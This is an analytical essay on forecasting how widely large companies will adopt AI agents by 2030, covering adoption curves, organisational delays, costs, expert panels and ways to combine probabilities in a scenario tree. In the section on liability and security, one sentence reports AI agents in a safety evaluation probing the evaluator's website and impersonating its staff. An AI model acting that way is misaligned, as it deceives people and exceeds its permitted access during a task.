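McKinsey's figure for large organisations rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. If the ceiling K is 100%, the ratio of the share A to the remaining room, A/(K − A), rose from 27/73, or 0.37, to 40/60, or 0.67, a factor of 1.8. Another year at that rate would bring the ratio to 1.2 and the share to 1.2/2.2, or 55%, in 2027. If the ceiling is 60%, the ratio rose from 27/33 to 40/20, a factor of 2.4, and the same calculation gives a 2027 share of 50%.

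| Survey | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 27% | 27% |
| 2026 (actual) | 40% | 40% |
| 2027 | 55% | 50% |
| 2028 | 68% | 55% |
| 2029 | 80% | 58% |
| 2030 | 88% | 59% |

*The ceilings are illustrative.*

The two curves end almost 30 points apart, but it would be hard to tell from the 2027 survey which one adoption is following. McKinsey's margin of error is about four points, and the errors in the first two figures carry over into the forecast. If the 2025 sample was as large as the 2026 one, sampling error alone gives a 2027 range of about 45% to 64% with the higher ceiling and 43% to 54% with the lower one. Solving for the ceiling doesn't help either, because small differences in the 2027 result change the answer too much. A result of 50% would imply a ceiling of 61%, 52% would imply 72%, and 55% would imply 108%, which is impossible.

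The choice of model adds more uncertainty. If companies don't influence each other (q = 0 in the Bass model) and the ceiling is 100%, the same two surveys lead to a forecast of 51% in 2027, close to the logistic curve's forecast with the low ceiling, but 73% in 2030.

Any two points also fit a curve of this kind perfectly, so the fit isn't evidence that the curve is right. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share at smaller organisations was flat at 22%. The same method would predict that it will stay at 22% forever, which few people would believe. The rise among large organisations deserves the same suspicion until there are more surveys.

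### How the branches change the curve

Better AI can raise the ceiling on adoption by making agents worthwhile for companies that had no suitable work for them. It can also speed up adoption, for example because new agents need less setup. Or it may do neither until agents pass a capability threshold. In the table, every row starts from 40% adoption in 2026, and the yearly factor is the number by which A/(K − A) is multiplied each year, where A is adoption and K is its ceiling.

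| Effect of better AI | Ceiling | Yearly factor | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2.1 | 52% | 60% | 65% | 67% |
| Faster spread | 70% | 3 | 56% | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| Higher ceiling | 90% | 2.1 | 56% | 70% | 79% | 85% |
| Agents pass a gate in mid-2028 | 70%, then 90% | 2.1 | 52% | 60% | 73% | 81% |

*All ceilings and factors are illustrative.*

The first row could describe a plateau that begins today. Adoption still rises by 27 points, because companies now experimenting finish their trials and others copy them. A plateau may even encourage some cautious buyers, who no longer worry that a better model will make their investment obsolete.

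On the breakthrough branch, adoption may lag far behind ability. Suppose AI matches people in the middle of 2029 and the ceiling immediately rises from 70% to 100%. At the same yearly factor, the share rises from 65% to 79% by the 2030 survey. That is only 12 points higher than on the plateau branch, even though the AI on the two branches would be completely different. The branches should differ more in how much work companies hand over to AI, which the McKinsey figure doesn't measure.

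A forecaster also shouldn't raise the ceiling just because a capability index has risen. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead its index, met its standard for an employee.

### What holds companies up

The yearly factor combines several delays. In a 2025 survey, Deloitte found that 38% of organisations were piloting agents but only 11% had them in production. Companies often put agents into processes designed for people. Redesigning those processes takes longer because someone first has to find out how the work is really done. Dell's chief technology officer, John Roese, told Deloitte that a company without solid processes should not go ahead.

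Agents also need access to data. In another of Deloitte's 2025 surveys, 48% of organisations said the searchability of their data was a challenge for automation, and 47% said the same of its reusability. Old software makes data harder to access, but agents can sometimes work around it. Toyota staff used to go through 50 to 100 mainframe screens to find out when a vehicle would reach a dealer, and an agent now gives them the answer directly.

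Liability and security concerns slow adoption even when an agent works well. A company must settle who pays if an agent harms a customer, and its insurer and supplier may disagree. The insurer Mapfre lets agents handle routine damage assessments but keeps a person involved in customer communication. An agent with a password is also a security risk. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation probed its website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

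Buying an agent takes time too. At Dell, a finance partner and the head of the business unit must sign off on a material return before an agent goes into production, and a review board must approve the design. Staff then have to learn to use it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this learning at a software company that was almost an ideal case, with no limits on AI spending. In June 2025, its technology chief told each engineer to double their number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

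Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using the AI tools and doubled only after roughly nine months. The company approached its target in the tenth month. The developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact effect of AI is uncertain. Still, if good engineers with unlimited access need most of a year to double their output, an accounts department will probably need longer.

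Better AI would shorten some of these delays, such as writing the software that connects two databases, but not others, such as waiting for an insurer's decision. In an illustrative case, procurement takes three months, data access four, the security review three and process redesign eight, one after the other, for a total of 18 months. If agents halved the time for data access and redesign, the total would fall to 12 months.

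### More code, few more products

Even where agents have spread fastest, much of the extra work never reaches a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (recorded changes to code) by 180%, but developers worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

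New apps also became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The data can't show whether the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links. People still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release, and a surplus of code can't replace that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two had equal weight at the start (an illustrative assumption), output at one stage would be:

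output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code and H is the human effort in the next stage, both relative to their levels before AI. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if X is 2.8 and H rises to 1.5, output rises by 80%. So once X reaches 2.8 with H still at 1, adding reviewers raises output far more than improving the coding agent does.

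He and colleagues saw this bottleneck form. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated reviews overtook human ones in coverage, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter review had done no visible harm by April 2026. Using AI for reviews may not remove the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey-based study, found no evidence that it does, and reports that a growing volume of code may be what leads developers to try AI reviews.

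These results concern software, and Demirer and colleagues did not cover programs that companies build for internal use, so they could have missed much of the benefit to large companies.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the term "productivity J-curve" for the way measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point when a technology requires a lot of reorganisation. Suppose a company has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around agents, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5%, because the accounts include the ten salaries but not the value of the new processes. Two years later, all 100 employees are making units again, and output is 120.

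Company surveys fit the first part of this curve. Tinkoff and colleagues find that the share of organisations reporting any effect of AI on profit has stayed at 37%. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* reports that only 5% to 10% of large American firms said their investment had fully paid off. At least half in each of three industry groups expected full payback to take five to six years. The survey had only 60 respondents, about 20 per group.

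However, a technology that will never pay off produces the same early figures. The J-curve explains why poor returns in 2026 don't prove that agents have failed, but it doesn't establish that returns will rise later. The dip also puts adoption at risk, because managers may cancel a project when its returns are lowest.

### Slow diffusion or fast displacement?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people, organisations and institutions limit the speed of adoption, however quickly AI improves. They therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, and adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

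The opposing argument is that agents can do part of their own installation, unlike electric motors, which could not rebuild the factories they powered. Agents can read the manual for an old system, write the code to connect to it and test the result. Where installation is easy, they have spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22% to 29% used them, within months of the tools' release. But a single developer can adopt a coding agent in an afternoon, without the legal or insurance review that an enterprise may need.

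New firms could also displace slow ones, and there are signs that having no old processes to redesign helps them. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that coding agents are already ubiquitous in a sample of newly created GitHub projects, and that they wrote almost all of the code in many of them. A study by He and colleagues found large gains in code repositories created since 2022 and hardly any in older ones. Some established suppliers are already losing business. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a software product or feature because it could build one with coding agents.

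But growing a new company is much harder than starting a new project. A start-up with $10 million in revenue that doubled every year would need more than six and a half years to reach $1 billion, McKinsey's threshold for a large company. Start-ups can therefore do little to change the 2030 figure directly, but fear of them could make large companies adopt agents faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for the redesign of core processes, where the institutional delays they describe apply in full. It is weaker for the McKinsey figure, because a large company can scale agents in its IT department without changing anything else. A forecaster can therefore accept that diffusion is slow and still expect a high share of companies to be scaling agents in 2030.

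### What agents cost

An agent's bill depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price of each one. After every step, the model typically reads the whole record of its work again. If each step adds c tokens to the record, then over N steps it reads about:

c × N(N + 1)/2

The cloud-services company DoiT cites an analysis in which a typical 50-step coding session uses about a million input tokens and only 40,000 output tokens. If the model processes the whole record again at each step, that works out to about 780 new tokens a step. At that rate, doubling the session to 100 steps would nearly quadruple the input, to almost four million tokens. The cost can rise less steeply, because suppliers often charge less for text the model has already processed and agents can shorten the record.

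Researchers disagree about whether a completed task is getting cheaper. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best models rose three- to 18-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared list prices across the market and estimated that the price per token for a given ability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall in the last seven months of that period. The paper could not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

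These findings conflict less than they seem to. According to Zhu, the 13-fold estimate follows the cheapest way to reach each level of performance. He can't test that estimate because his own task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some performance level, and his token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. A company's costs should fall fast if it keeps giving agents the same work and switches to the cheapest adequate model, but they may rise every year if it always uses the newest model for harder work.

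Ord worries about the second case. He points out that over seven years, models became 4,000 times larger and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, while the tasks grew from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. The AI safety group Redwood Research replies that the models' cost should be compared with a person's. It estimates that the leading models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this percentage has not risen as the tasks got longer.

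When an agent's attempt costs 3% as much as a person's work, checking the work costs more than doing it. Suppose a task takes a clerk ten hours and costs $450. An agent's attempt costs $13.50. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the agent needs two on average, for a total of $27. A reviewer who earns the clerk's wage and spends an hour on each attempt adds $90. The wage and the review time are illustrative, but they suggest that cheaper tokens alone will rarely make an unprofitable use of agents profitable.

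Companies still struggle to control and predict what they spend on agents. In SnapLogic's survey, 89% of respondents had overspent on agents to some degree, and 64% of all respondents had done so moderately or significantly. Only 42% could accurately forecast their spending on AI and tokens. SnapLogic sells tools for controlling such costs, and its sample is unusually keen on agents, since 85% said they were deploying them at scale or fully prepared to. In McKinsey's survey, about 20% said operating costs had constrained their use of AI, while most planned to invest more. For now, cost is a reason to forecast somewhat slower adoption, and a weaker reason to forecast a lower ceiling.

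## Where the probabilities come from

A scenario tree needs a probability for every branch. The OECD and the British government deliberately publish their scenarios without probabilities, so a forecaster has to get them from expert panels, forecasting platforms, simulation models or the history of other technologies.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. In interviews, they asked nine specialists what performance they expected by 2030, but not how likely each scenario was. The answers still give some information about likelihood. The specialists expected performance that matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. Some also found it plausible that progress would stall, and some that AI would match or surpass people.

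The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods outside the scope of its study. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, so neither more data nor a calculation of probabilities can resolve it. This argument against assigning probabilities is less convincing for the outcome of this tree, a percentage in a named survey, because its range is known, though it may hold for AI's effect on society. The office also expresses probabilities in words. It concludes that AI will "likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030, which one reader may take to mean 60% and another 90%.

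Climate researchers had the same dispute in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and called them equally sound. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, argued in *Nature* that policymakers can't judge the danger of extreme warming without knowing how likely it is. He said that if experts declined to estimate this, readers would do it themselves with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, so the probabilities that natural scientists derive from repeated measurements don't apply. They feared that spurious expert opinion would hide the uncertainty.

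Schneider was right that readers would assign their own probabilities. Many researchers treated a later high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", although its developers had meant it as a high-end case. Other readers weight all scenarios equally, which makes the probabilities depend on how many scenarios there are. Equal weights give a stall in AI progress a 25% chance with the OECD's four scenarios and no chance with the five British ones.

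Grübler and Nakićenović's point about choices does apply to AI, which is another reason to add a separate fork for a law that halts progress. But a company still relies on probabilities even if it leaves them out of the tree. The wholesaler's $10 million rebuild earns $25 million if enough customers use agents, so it breaks even at a 40% chance of success. If the managers turn it down, they are in effect betting that the chance is lower. If they write their estimate down, their colleagues can at least challenge it.

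Some scenario exercises include weights. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) assigns weights to three projections of AI progress over the next 36 months. Metaculus and FLI's *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a workshop that combined four scenarios for 2030 with probability questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warn against treating the results as authoritative.

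### Expert panels

A panel asks many specialists the same precisely worded questions, usually asks for their reasons too, and repeats some questions later to see how opinions change. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists, and compares their answers with those of the general public and of superforecasters, who have a record of exceptionally accurate predictions.

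LEAP's scenario question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) quotes the question, which asks what percentage of panelists will choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The answers are therefore predicted vote shares, not probabilities that can be used directly in a scenario tree. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), which leaves about 49% for moderate.

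If all panelists will agree in 2030 on which scenario came true, an expected share of 23% means a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if progress is certain to be moderate and 23% of panelists will call it rapid anyway, the expected share is still 23%, while the chance of rapid progress is zero. An expected share of 23% implies only that the chance of at least half the panel choosing "rapid" is no more than 46% (0.23 ÷ 0.5). According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the figures as probabilities and revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

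In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for the probabilities of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress.

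That 38.6% covers both a stall and a slowdown, because respondents had no separate option for a stall, so it is closer to an upper limit on the probability of the plateau branch than an estimate of it. Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario, and found that experts disagreed more about the effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. Those questions covered growth and employment, not the use of agents, but experts will probably disagree about the adoption forks at least as much as about the capability forks.

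LEAP has also asked about METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the median answers from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Even chance of an 8-hour horizon by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
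| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so it would have to double about every seven months to reach 3.4 hours by December. At that pace, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert apparently expects progress to slow sharply after 2026, though the two median answers may come from different experts.

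On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (Naam gives about four hours). The best model was thus already most of the way to the experts' year-end forecast, with more than seven months left.

A panel can also supply the conditional forecasts that a tree needs. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how they would expect progress and its effects on society to change if AI systems achieved hypothetical test results. A company could ask its own advisers similar questions, such as how many large firms would let agents act alone if the reliability gate were passed in 2028. The main weakness of panels is that their answers depend on how questions are worded. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same event in different ways can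 shift the estimated date by 10 to 15 years.

### Forecasting platforms

On a platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and revise it when news arrives. The site combines the entries and scores forecasters once the outcome is known. This method produces an up-to-date probability at little cost, and works best for questions that settle soon. A forecaster who gives a date for human-level AI may wait ten years for a score, and so has little incentive to be careful.

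80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, based on nearly 2,000 responses. AGI is roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board. The median forecast is much closer than in 2020, when it was 50 years away, but both dates moved two years later in the year before February 2026. Metaculus' definition of AGI is also a poor match for office agents, because it omits the ability to work on long tasks, which an accounts department needs, and requires general robotic abilities that are irrelevant there.

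### Simulation models

A simulation model breaks a forecast into inputs that are easier to estimate. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, then runs the model thousands of times, drawing each input's value at random from its distribution. If an event happens by 2028 in 40% of the runs, its estimated probability is 40%.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses such a model to forecast the automated coder. This is an AI system so good that a leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. A simplified version needs only three inputs. Call the factor by which AI speeds up the developer's engineers today U, the factor that corresponds to an automated coder V, and the doubling time of the gain (U − 1) d. Then:

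months until the automated coder = d × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U, 20 for V and five months for d, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The result depends heavily on estimates that nobody can check closely:

| Speed-up today | Basis | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | May 2028 |
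| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The full model also includes growth in computing power and staff, and AI's own contribution to research. It can use METR's time horizons or the leading developer's revenue to estimate how capable an automated coder must be, and each forecaster chooses how much weight to give each method. All three methods produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same few people guessed the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

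Random draws cover uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead allowed for this by hand, lowering the model's probability that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues switched to forecasting a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now expect it to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given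 it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

They changed their minds after METR's investigation at Anthropic, where METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many forecasters are only now catching up with evidence they should have used months ago. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) describes other experts who have brought their dates forward. If many of them reacted to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report.

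### Reference classes

A forecaster can also ignore the details of AI and look at what happened to similar technologies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. It also notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

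Choosing the reference class is difficult. Airliners stopped getting faster, the discovery of new kinds of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips improved steadily for decades, and DNA sequencing got cheaper at an increasing rate. Somebody picked these cases to illustrate four different outcomes, so they don't show that each outcome has a 25% chance. A proper class would need technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

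The result also depends on what the forecaster measures. Airliners' speed levelled off, but flying kept getting cheaper and more common. The clock speed of computer chips levelled off in the mid-2000s, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. A forecaster who compares AI to aircraft could therefore be predicting either a plateau or decades of growing use.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice matters. If a trend has lasted n years without stopping, the rule gives it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of lasting another year. Multiplying these chances over the next m years cancels the terms in between and leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The table applies this to the four years from 2027 to 2030:

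| When the trend began | Years so far | Chance that it stops by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, start of the OECD's data on computing power | 16 | 19% |
| 2019, start of METR's time horizon series | 7 | 33% |
| 2024, start of METR's faster growth | 2 | 57% |

*All probabilities illustrative.*

The rule assumes we know only how long the trend has lasted, but we know more than that about AI. A reference class is most useful as a starting point that a forecaster adjusts for specific evidence, such as limits on chips and power. It also exposes overconfidence. Someone who gives a plateau a 2% chance should be able to explain why AI is so much less likely to plateau than other technologies were.

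### Why the dates differ

The published dates range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they refer to different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | AGI, including robotics | None | 2033 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI for non-physical work, as judged by a majority of LEAP's panel | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
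| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same as above | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires much more than an AI system that does excellent research. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Definitions matter just as much within a single survey. In one that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median date AI researchers gave was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

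Some forecasts have conditions that are easy to miss. The median expert on LEAP's panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster should therefore use them only on the branch without a law that slows development, because applying them to the whole tree would overstate the chance of a breakthrough.

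Some disagreement remains even after accounting for differences in definitions and conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume that AI is already speeding up AI research substantially and will speed it up increasingly, while the median expert's dates for the 80% horizon imply a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

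The breakthrough branch, on which AI matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work, requires more than an automated coder but less than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. The probabilities of those two therefore give rough upper and lower limits for the branch's probability, though the range is very wide. LEAP's experts give the institute's AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), so their chance for 2030 must be lower.

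### Combining forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give the plateau branch a 10%, 30% and 60% chance. The simplest way to combine them is the arithmetic mean, which is 33%. Another is to convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and take the geometric mean of the odds:

(0.111 × 0.429 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 0.415

Converting back gives 0.415 ÷ 1.415, or 29%.

The arithmetic mean is defensible when the forecasters hold rival theories, one of which is right, and we have no reason to prefer any of them. The probability of a plateau is then the average of its probabilities under each theory. Arithmetic means of the branch probabilities also add up to one, whereas the forecaster has to rescale geometric means.

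The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when the forecasters share a broad view but have looked at different evidence, because it gives more influence to confident forecasts. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds also double, so the result is the same whether the forecasts are combined before or after the update. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. But a single carelessly extreme forecast can distort the geometric mean. If the first forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 10%, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 30%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 8%.

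If forecasters have independent evidence, even the geometric mean may be too cautious. Suppose three people start from even odds, each finds independent evidence, and all end up at 70%. Their combined evidence justifies odds of (7/3)³ to 1, or a probability of about 93%. Forecasters of AI mostly study the same charts and reports, so any correction for independent evidence should be small.

For the plateau branch, the arithmetic mean is usually the better choice because experts disagree mainly about what drives progress. A forecaster should also keep the individual answers, since the median expert's range leaves out the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

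An analyst can give some experts' forecasts more weight than others. A method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke starts with calibration questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. An expert might give ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. A well-calibrated expert misses about one in ten, and would miss five or more only about once in 600 such tests. The experts whose ranges are reliable and narrow get the most weight. As an illustration, if the three forecasters above earned weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the combined chance of a plateau would be 21% instead of 33%.

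The method works only if skill at the calibration questions carries over to the question being forecast. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders. Likewise, someone good at predicting benchmark scores may be no better than others at predicting what insurers will allow. A company should therefore use separate calibration questions for agents' ability and for adoption. LEAP's question about the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 will soon provide one for ability.

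### How forecasters have done

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about long-term risks, including questions about AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems achieved this in July 2025. On this question, the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' was (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50%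 forecast would have scored.

Forecasters get the lowest (best) average score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast's quality, since an event with a 2.3% chance still happens about one time in 43.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the same tournament also underestimated scores on three well-known language-model benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. These results aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all the scores at once. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were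 about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, which also covered topics such as climate and nuclear risk. General forecasting skill therefore did not keep superforecasters from underestimating AI progress.

A forecaster should therefore shift panel estimates of benchmark scores upwards, but not by a fixed amount, because the optimists on a panel may already have made the correction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes another round of low median forecasts, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a programming test's hard problems by 2030. Faster progress on benchmarks also doesn't mean that companies will adopt agents sooner than a panel expects.

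*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In August 2026, its authors estimated that AI had progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in their story. Kokotajlo calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the story, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right. Unlike the August estimate, which combined several measures, this result covers one measure at one company, so it doesn't mean that progress overall is ahead of the story.

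The authors grade their own work and chose which predictions to include, though they also list clear misses. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the survey they used to track public attention to AI showed no increase. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but the scenario was never a shared best guess. Lifland's own median for a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder was 2030, while their model at the time gave December 2028. In August, he thought his own date looked more accurate.

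### A forecast that nobody can settle

In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. This is one of the few prominent forecasts about companies' use of agents rather than what agents can do.

In the SnapLogic survey, 54% of respondents worked at firms that had abandoned AI projects. This doesn't confirm Gartner's forecast a year early, because the survey counted firms and the forecast is about projects. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 firms have ten projects each. If 54 of them abandon one project each, they cancel 5.4% of all projects, but if they abandon eight each, they cancel 43%. The survey result would be 54% in both cases. SnapLogic's figure also covers AI projects in general, but only those that firms abandoned because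 the business value was unclear.

To settle Gartner's forecast, someone would have to track a fixed list of projects, such as all those that a group of companies had funded by June 2025. Otherwise, projects started in 2027 would lower the cancelled share because they would have had little time to fail. The question would also need a rule for projects that a company merges or restarts with another supplier. Gartner gave no probability, so nobody could compute a Brier score for the forecast even with the data.

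Even if Gartner is right about cancellations, most large companies could still end up using agents. If a company starts five projects, each with an independent 40% chance of cancellation, the chance that at least one survives is 99% (1 − 0.4⁵). Real projects within a company often fail for the same reason, so the true chance would be lower. But McKinsey counts any organisation that is scaling agents in at least one function, so a high cancellation rate is weak evidence that adoption will plateau at a low level.

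## Calculating the tree, updating it and acting on it

Once every branch has a probability, calculating a scenario tree takes only multiplication and addition. Consider a tree with three forks. The first is the path of AI ability: a plateau that starts by the end of 2027, a breakthrough, or continued progress, which covers everything in between. The second is whether agents pass both the reliability and memory gates by the end of 2028. The third is whether adoption is high at the end of 2029, meaning that at least 70% of large organisations are scaling agents and more than half of those let agents finish half-day jobs alone.

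| Path of AI ability | Probability | Chance that agents pass both gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| Continued progress | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Breakthrough | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.5475 |

*All figures illustrative.*

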